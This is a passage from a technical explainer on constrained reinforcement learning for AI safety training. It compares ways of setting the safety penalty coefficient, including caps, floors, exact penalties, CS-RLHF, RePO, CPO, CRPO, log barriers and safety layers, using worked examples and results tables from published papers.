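share = length of safety gradient / (length of safety gradient + length of reward gradient)

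This split is approximate in PPO because clipping depends on the combined advantage. In GRPO, a substitute that needs less compute is to log the actual cost and reward weights for each group, along with the fraction of groups in which the costs differ at all.

Interpreting the share requires knowing the true cost. In the worked example at x = 1.5, the cost is 50% over the limit, the reward's slope is 1, and the penalty's slope equals its actual weight.

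| Actual weight of the cost | Safety share | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | rises |
| 1 | 50% | stays 50% over the limit |
| 2 | 67% | falls |

In this example, if the cost is above the limit and the share is half or less, training isn't correcting the violation, whatever λ is. Half is only a rough threshold in a large network, because the two gradients are rarely exactly opposed. The software can check more directly by using the same two gradients to calculate whether a small step along the combined gradient would lower the cost.

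## Bounds on the coefficient, and methods that do without one

A developer who doesn't fully trust an automatic rule can put a cap or a floor on the coefficient. In the worked example, with reward 4x − x², cost x and a limit of 1, the correct λ is 2. A cap below 2 therefore lets the cost exceed the limit, and a floor above 2 reduces reward more than the limit requires.

| Bound on λ | λ settles at | Cost | Reward |
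|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| cap of 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| cap of 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| floor of 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| floor of 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.44 |

### Caps

With the cap of 1, dual ascent raises λ to 1 and then can't raise it further, even though the cost stays 50% above the limit. The plot of λ is then flat, just as it would be if λ had settled at the right value, so a training log should record whether λ is at its cap.

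A high enough cap does no harm and can steady a run. In the oscillating run described earlier, with a cap of 2.5, λ falls only to 1.74 after reaching the cap, instead of to 0.17, and the cost climbs back only to 1.04 instead of 1.28. But the cost first comes down to the limit at time 0.86 instead of 0.36, and the total excess over the run is 0.37 with or without the cap.

Capping λ at 2.5 would be harmless, because the earlier calculation from one known safe policy showed that the correct λ is no higher than that. That calculation requires the best reward achievable within the limit, which a developer usually doesn't know. Using the best reward achievable without any limit instead raises the cap to 4.5.

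Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) used a different criterion to choose caps in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks that adapt to a new task from their own history of actions and outcomes, without changing their parameters. During deployment, a multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and software updates it after each episode based on the actual cost. To set the cap, they tested eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 on training tasks and took the largest value up to which the final return (the total reward per episode) stayed above 75% of its value without a multiplier. The cap was 1 in a grid world and 10 or 30 in four simulated robot tasks.

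This criterion protects the return but does not account for the cost limit. In the worked example, the reward without a penalty is 4, so λ has to keep the reward above 3. Of the values that Kwon and colleagues tested, λ = 1 passes with a reward of 3.75, and λ = 3 fails with a reward of 1.75. The cap would be 1, which leaves the cost at 1.5.

In their tests, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, compared with holding it at zero. For a four-legged robot, the share fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its cap, so the caps may rarely have mattered, although individual deployments could still have reached them.

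### Floors

A floor limits the damage when the measured cost is too low. With the meter that always read 0.5 too low, a floor of 2 would have kept the true cost at 1 instead of 1.5. A floor sacrifices the most reward when the model needs no penalty. With a limit of 3 instead of 1, the best reward is 4, but a floor of 2.5 would hold the reward at 2.44.

A floor can't help against harm that the cost model doesn't detect, because the penalty on it is zero at any λ.

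### Exact penalties

A fixed penalty can also apply only to the part of the cost above the limit:

reward − κ × max(0, cost − d)

In the worked example, the cost settles at 1.25 when the penalty strength κ is 1.5, and exactly at the limit of 1 when κ is 2 or higher. At κ = 2 and above, the penalty's slope above the limit is at least as steep as the reward's. There is no penalty below the limit, so raising κ further doesn't push x any lower. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a finite strength gives the exact solution. A squared penalty, (ρ/2) × excess², always leaves some excess, for example 0.09 at ρ = 20.

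The required strength in this example equals the correct multiplier. If software caps λ at κ, the largest possible value of λ(cost − d) is κ times the excess when cost is above the limit, and zero otherwise. A multiplier capped at κ therefore has the same solution as a fixed penalty of strength κ on the excess. The fixed penalty applies at full strength from the first update and doesn't accumulate a total that could overshoot, but it won't increase if it is too weak.

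An exact penalty also solves the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, which no ordinary fixed coefficient can solve. With sin x limited to 0.6, the correct x has a cosine of 0.8. The alternative, x = π/2, has a cosine of 0 and exceeds the limit by 0.4, so it scores worse than the correct x when κ is above 2. The correct multiplier is only 0.75, so the penalty has to be stronger than the multiplier when the problem has a duality gap. Gradient descent could still get stuck at π/2, as it does at κ = 3 when a run starts above x = 1.25.

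In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a version with a limit in every state. A single penalty strength, κ, is enough for all states if it is at least as large as the largest multiplier any state needs. They acknowledge that this maximum is hard to calculate and that the multiplier may be infinite for some very dangerous states. They set κ to 5 on all their tasks. On a task with a speed limit, results hardly changed once κ was large enough.

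### A fixed penalty for language models

Pandit and colleagues apply this idea to language models in CS-RLHF, which replaces the multiplier in Safe RLHF with a fixed penalty of strength 20. Their cost model scores each response between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). If the mean cost of a batch is above the limit, the penalty applies at full strength in that update. Otherwise the model trains on the reward alone.

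In the worked example, this rule makes x hover near the limit. When x is just above the limit, an update pushes it down with a force of 18 (the penalty's 20 minus the reward's slope of 2). When x is just below, an update pushes it up with a force of 2. The penalty is therefore active in about one update in ten, and its average weight is about 2, the correct multiplier. A stronger penalty would be active less often but would make each correction more abrupt.

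Pandit and colleagues prove that if the reward's absolute value never exceeds R_max, a penalty strength of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the limit. But their proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero, and reward models often give negative scores. Suppose the only safe response has a reward of −1, and an unsafe one has a reward of +1 and a cost 0.15 above the limit. For ε = 0.1 and R_max = 1, the theorem requires a strength of 10. The unsafe response then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is still higher than the safe response's −1. Doubling the required strength to 2R_max/ε removes the need for the assumption.

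The guarantee is also loose. If reward scores reach 10, a strength of 20 allows an excess of at least 0.5, half the cost scale. Pandit and colleagues chose the strength by experiment rather than from R_max. They also acknowledge that the method limits only the average cost.

They separated the effects of the new cost model from those of the new penalty by training four models and testing them on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. They used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as a second judge.

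| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, by people | Safe and helpful, by people | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed, on excess | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed, on excess | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. This supports the fixed penalty, but its strength of 20 is far above the 0.5 to 1 at which Safe RLHF started its multiplier, so part of the gain may come from the penalty's greater weight rather than its form.

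The penalty's strength still needed tuning. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. A fixed value of 30 moved all responses into the safe region but made them much less helpful. In theory, once an exact penalty is strong enough, making it stronger doesn't change the solution. The training settings may explain why the results differ from the theory. They list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, although costs can't be negative. If these signs are right, every batch exceeds the limit, the penalty never switches off, and the method is equivalent to using an ordinary fixed coefficient. But the minus signs may be a mistake, because the paper elsewhere treats 0.5 as the boundary of safety.

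Pandit and colleagues also applied the penalty to individual responses after training. For each of 80 prompts, they generated ten responses and selected the one with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty for that response's excess cost. A human expert judged 76 of the responses from CS-RLHF safe, compared with 49 from Safe RLHF. Very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones in this method, because the penalty applies to each response before any averaging.

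### A multiplier that only rises

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues that averages only the positive parts of the costs, updates its coefficient by

λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(0, cost), λ_max)

This rule cannot lower λ, so a stretch of safe behaviour doesn't weaken the penalty before the next difficult prompts arrive. Peng and colleagues say this λ is therefore not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense.

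A coefficient that only rises would lower the reward too much if it applied to the whole cost. If λ in the worked example ever reached 3, the cost would stay at 0.5 and the reward at 1.75 for the rest of the run. With a penalty on the excess alone, the same λ leaves the cost at 1 and the reward at 3. The one-way rule is practical only because RePO's penalty doesn't apply to safe responses.

Random errors still push λ up. If a response's true cost is zero and the cost model adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the positive part of the estimated cost averages 0.04. At α = 0.5, λ then rises by 0.02 per update, or 20 over a thousand updates, even though the model being trained is safe. A cost model that overstated harm early in training would also raise λ permanently. Peng and colleagues added the cap, λ_max, because λ could otherwise grow too fast to control.

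For unsafe responses, their software keeps Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ. Once λ is large, increasing it further therefore makes little difference, so both the growth and the cap have less effect.

### Settings tuned on an outer objective

Another group of methods adjusts the multiplier's settings instead of bounding the multiplier. After an ordinary training update, these methods evaluate the new model on separate data using a second, outer objective. They then compute the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the result with respect to a setting, and use it to adjust that setting to improve the result. The outer objective determines whether the method can trade safety for return.

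*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) tunes the learning rate of the multiplier λ. Its outer objective is the error of the network that predicts future reward minus λ times cost. Minimising this error therefore pushes λ towards values that make the total predictable, and doesn't directly push for high return or low cost. The paper also tested the policy's loss as the outer objective, but that gave the worst results.

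On a pole-balancing task, when the limit was reachable, the learning rate rose during the early violations and fell once the cost was near the limit. When the limit was unreachable, the learning rate fell almost to zero and λ froze while the violations continued. Calian and colleagues intended this, because their method is for limits that are undesirable but not catastrophic to violate. For a firm safety limit, freezing λ removes the warning that a steadily rising multiplier gives. λ might also stay frozen if the limit later became reachable, because each update to the learning rate is scaled by its current value, so it recovers slowly from near zero.

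The table averages their results over four simulated control tasks and many limits, some of them unreachable. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Training | Return | Average excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 |
| Multiplier, fixed learning rate | 648 | 0.17 |
| Multiplier, tuned learning rate | 921 | 0.24 |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 684 | 0.17 |

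Tuning the learning rate raised both the return and the excess by more than 40%. Calian and colleagues ranked the methods by return minus 1,000 times the excess, which puts the tuned version first. With a weight above about 3,700 instead of 1,000, the ordinary multiplier would rank above it. On the tasks whose limits were easiest to meet, the two performed about equally well.

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the cost limit automatically. The cost is an estimated probability of a future violation, so the starting limit of 1 allows everything. The method then moves the limit to increase an outer objective, which is the multiplier times the predicted cost, minus the predicted reward. Honari and colleagues explain that the limit should reflect the policy's worst-case performance.

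This objective does not set an acceptable level of risk. In the worked example, with plain gradient steps, the rule moves the limit in proportion to the change in cost, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the proportion is one to one and the limit starts at 1. A run that starts at x = 2 ends with both the cost and the limit at 1.5, while a run that starts at x = 0 ends with both at 0.5. Each run meets its final limit exactly, but that limit depends on where training began.

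Honari and colleagues compared this method with the same algorithm under a fixed, tuned limit.

| Task | Return, fixed limit | Return, moving limit | Violation rate, fixed limit | Violation rate, moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956 | 813 | 42% | 49% |
| Closing a drawer | 2.2 | 63.1 | 69% | 20% |
| Driving in a circle | 11.7 | 13.8 | 10% | 31% |
| Pushing a box | −6.6 | 7.5 | 66% | 0.4% |
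| Rotating an egg | 129 | 115 | 21% | 11% |

The moving limit greatly improved results on two tasks where the fixed version had failed, but on the driving task the return rose by 18% and violations tripled. If the designer's original limit was a real requirement, the driving result is drift toward the easy objective.

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) also loosens limits, but requires the developer to choose a penalty for doing so. The method raises the limit from d to d + u and applies a penalty of h(u). It stops where loosening the limit slightly more would increase the reward and the penalty by the same amount, so λ equals the slope of h.

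If loosening the limit by u adds a penalty of (α/2)u², the worked example settles at u = 2/(2 + α), giving a cost of 1.5 at α = 2 and 1.2 at α = 8. A squared penalty always allows some loosening, because the first small amount adds almost nothing to it. If the penalty is κ × u instead, the limit doesn't move at all when κ is at least 2, which makes the method an exact penalty method. The method can therefore trade safety for reward only by incurring a stated penalty, and u measures how much it has traded. The pointwise limits on language models described earlier use the same principle, and their penalty for loosening also grows with the square of the amount.

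### Steps that stay within the limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 as an alternative to a multiplier that accumulates over time. CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update. If g is the gradient of the reward, b the gradient of the cost and Δ the change in the policy's parameters, it chooses Δ to

maximize g·Δ subject to current cost + b·Δ ≤ d and KL(new policy, old policy) ≤ a small bound

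If no step within the KL bound can meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost most.

Suppose the KL bound in the worked example limits each change in x to 0.2. From x = 2, CPO moves to 1.8, 1.6 and so on, and reaches the limit of 1 after five steps. From x = 0.5, it moves to 0.7 and 0.9, then takes a half-length step to 1 and stays there. It doesn't overshoot or carry over a total from earlier violations. CPO still has a multiplier, but it calculates a new one for each small problem. At x = 1 this multiplier is again 2.

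The guarantee covers a single update from a policy within the limit, provided that the software solves the small problem with exact costs. The new policy's cost can then exceed d by at most

√(2δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the KL bound, γ the discount factor applied to future costs, and A the largest average increase in cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400 times A, so the bound says little in practice.

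CPO also relies on linear approximations and noisy gradients. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019, they compared CPO with Lagrangian methods and found that the Lagrangian methods stayed within the limits more reliably. They attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors. The finding is more credible because Achiam had also led the work on CPO.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), by Yang, Rosca and colleagues, splits the update into two steps. The policy first takes an ordinary step to increase the reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate limit. From x = 0.9, a reward step of 0.2 leads to 1.1, and the projection returns x to 1. The method is still subject to errors in the straight-line approximation of the cost.

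### Switching between objectives

Xu, Liang and Lan proposed a simpler rule in *CRPO* (2021). If the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the update increases the reward and ignores the cost. Otherwise it reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

Near x = 1, the reward's slope is 2 and the cost's slope is 1, so with equal step sizes the policy stays near x = 1 when it takes two cost steps for every reward step. This ratio equals the correct multiplier, although the software never calculates it. The policy can't drift because of a shrinking coefficient, since there is no coefficient, but if the cost measurement is too low, the software still takes reward steps when the policy is unsafe.

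Xu and colleagues prove that the reward shortfall and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates when the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each of a finite number of states. For neural networks, approximation errors add to both. The guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from those at which the software took a reward step, so it doesn't cover the final policy specifically. CRPO did better than a Lagrangian baseline in small control tasks, such as balancing a pole.

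Lexicographic ordering optimizes safety first and uses reward only to choose among the policies that tie on safety. It still needs a limit to be useful. In the worked example, if the first objective is to minimize cost, the result is x = 0 with no reward. If it is to minimize the excess over the limit, every x up to 1 ties, and x = 1 has the highest reward among them.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed learning algorithms for such rankings in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their policy-gradient version uses multipliers to keep the higher-ranked objectives near their best values while it improves the lower-ranked ones. The developer doesn't have to choose these multipliers, but they can lag behind the policy for the same reasons as any other multipliers. The convergence proofs require the higher-ranked objectives to settle before the lower-ranked ones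 change much.

### Log barriers

Interior-point policy optimization, which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in 2020, adds a term to the reward that falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit:

reward + (1/t) × ln(d − cost)

In the worked example, x settles at 0.91 when t is 5 and at 0.98 when t is 20. The barrier acts like a coefficient of 1/(t × (d − cost)), which grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit d. With a single constraint and a problem as well behaved as this one, the barrier reduces the reward by at most 1/t. At t = 20 the reward is 2.95 instead of 3.

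The safety term can't fade as the policy approaches the limit, but the logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the limit. Training therefore has to start from a safe policy, and a noisy measurement above the limit has to be handled separately. Liu and colleagues reported higher rewards and better compliance than their baselines on simulated control tasks.

### Blocking and correcting actions

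A safety layer leaves the training objective alone and changes unsafe actions before they take effect. In the version that Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018, a network learns to predict the next cost as a linear function of the action a, with slope g and intercept c. The layer then replaces the policy's action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is at most the limit δ:

corrected action = a − g × max(0, g·a + c − δ) / (g·g)

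In the worked example, this turns x = 2 into x = 1. The fraction is the multiplier of the correction problem, so the layer calculates a new coefficient for every action.

The correction keeps the robot safe only if the prediction is accurate and one step is enough to avoid the danger. A car already too close to a wall may have no safe next action. The nearest safe action also isn't necessarily the best one.

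Recovery RL trains a second policy to get out of danger. When the task policy proposes an action whose predicted risk is too high, the recovery policy takes over. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two policies can work against each other and leave the robot stuck at the edge of the safe region.

Their own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, trains the policy with the exact penalty described above. It then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps that reduce the action's predicted long-term cost. They compared it with both a single Lagrange multiplier and a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. The table gives the share of time steps with a violation on five of their six tasks.

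| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Recovery RL | One multiplier | Multiplier per state | Penalty and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Pole balancing | 12.9% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Drone path | 48.4% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Robot arm | 12.6% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Driving | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

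The original safety layer did worse than the single multiplier on three tasks and better only on the speed limit. On the robot arm, the two have identical results, including the error margins, which may be a copying mistake. Zhang and colleagues attribute the layer's weakness to its linear cost model and its one-step horizon. They also found that both multiplier methods are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate.

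On the speed-limit task, the policy violated the constraint in 5.1% of time steps with the exact penalty alone, 38.9% with the correction alone, and 0.6% with both. The correction works best when the policy has already learned to propose nearly safe actions. It makes each decision take about five times as long, although the system could still make 400 per second.

### Use on language models

Exact penalties and one-way multipliers have the most direct evidence on language models, from CS-RLHF and RePO. For CPO, CRPO, lexicographic ordering and log barriers, the tests described here all used simulated control tasks. CPO would also need calculations with the curvature of the KL divergence at every update, which take a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. A log barrier can't start from a model that is already above the limit, as models often are when safety training begins.

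CRPO's switch would be easier to adopt, because it only compares a batch's mean cost with the limit. CS-RLHF already works almost the same way, since a penalty of strength 20 leaves the reward little influence in any batch above the limit. Both rules would also allow safety compensation.

Peng and colleagues consider projection impractical when every response must be safe. A robot's action is a short list of numbers, but a response is one of an enormous number of possible texts, and the cost model provides no formula for finding the nearest safe one. The practical equivalent is to generate several complete responses and reject the unsafe ones. This prevents safety from losing weight during training, but the model may learn nothing about safety, which then depends entirely on the filter. Wachi and colleagues found that a filter can let more harm through as the number of candidates grows.
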